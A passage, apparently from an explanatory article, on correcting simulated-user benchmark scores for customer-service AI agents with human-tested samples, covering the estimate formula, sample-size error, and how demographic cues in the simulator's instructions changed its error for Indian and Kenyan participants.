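where *S* is the simulated success rate on all tasks, *H* is the human rate on the sample, and *S*ₕ is the simulated rate on the same sample. If an agent scores 75% overall in simulation, and 72% in simulation but 60% with people on the sample, the estimate is 63%.

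The sample has to be fairly large. With one human and one simulated conversation per task, the estimate could be off by about 20 points either way on 40 tasks, and by 6 or 7 points on 400. Each agent also needs its own correction, because one agent may cope better than another with terse or confused customers.

The correction applies only to people like those in the sample. The 451 participants all lived in the US, and 89% gave English as their main language. Changing the simulator's instructions does not reliably make it represent other people. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulator an Indian name and city, its average error for Indian participants fell by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and city raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.
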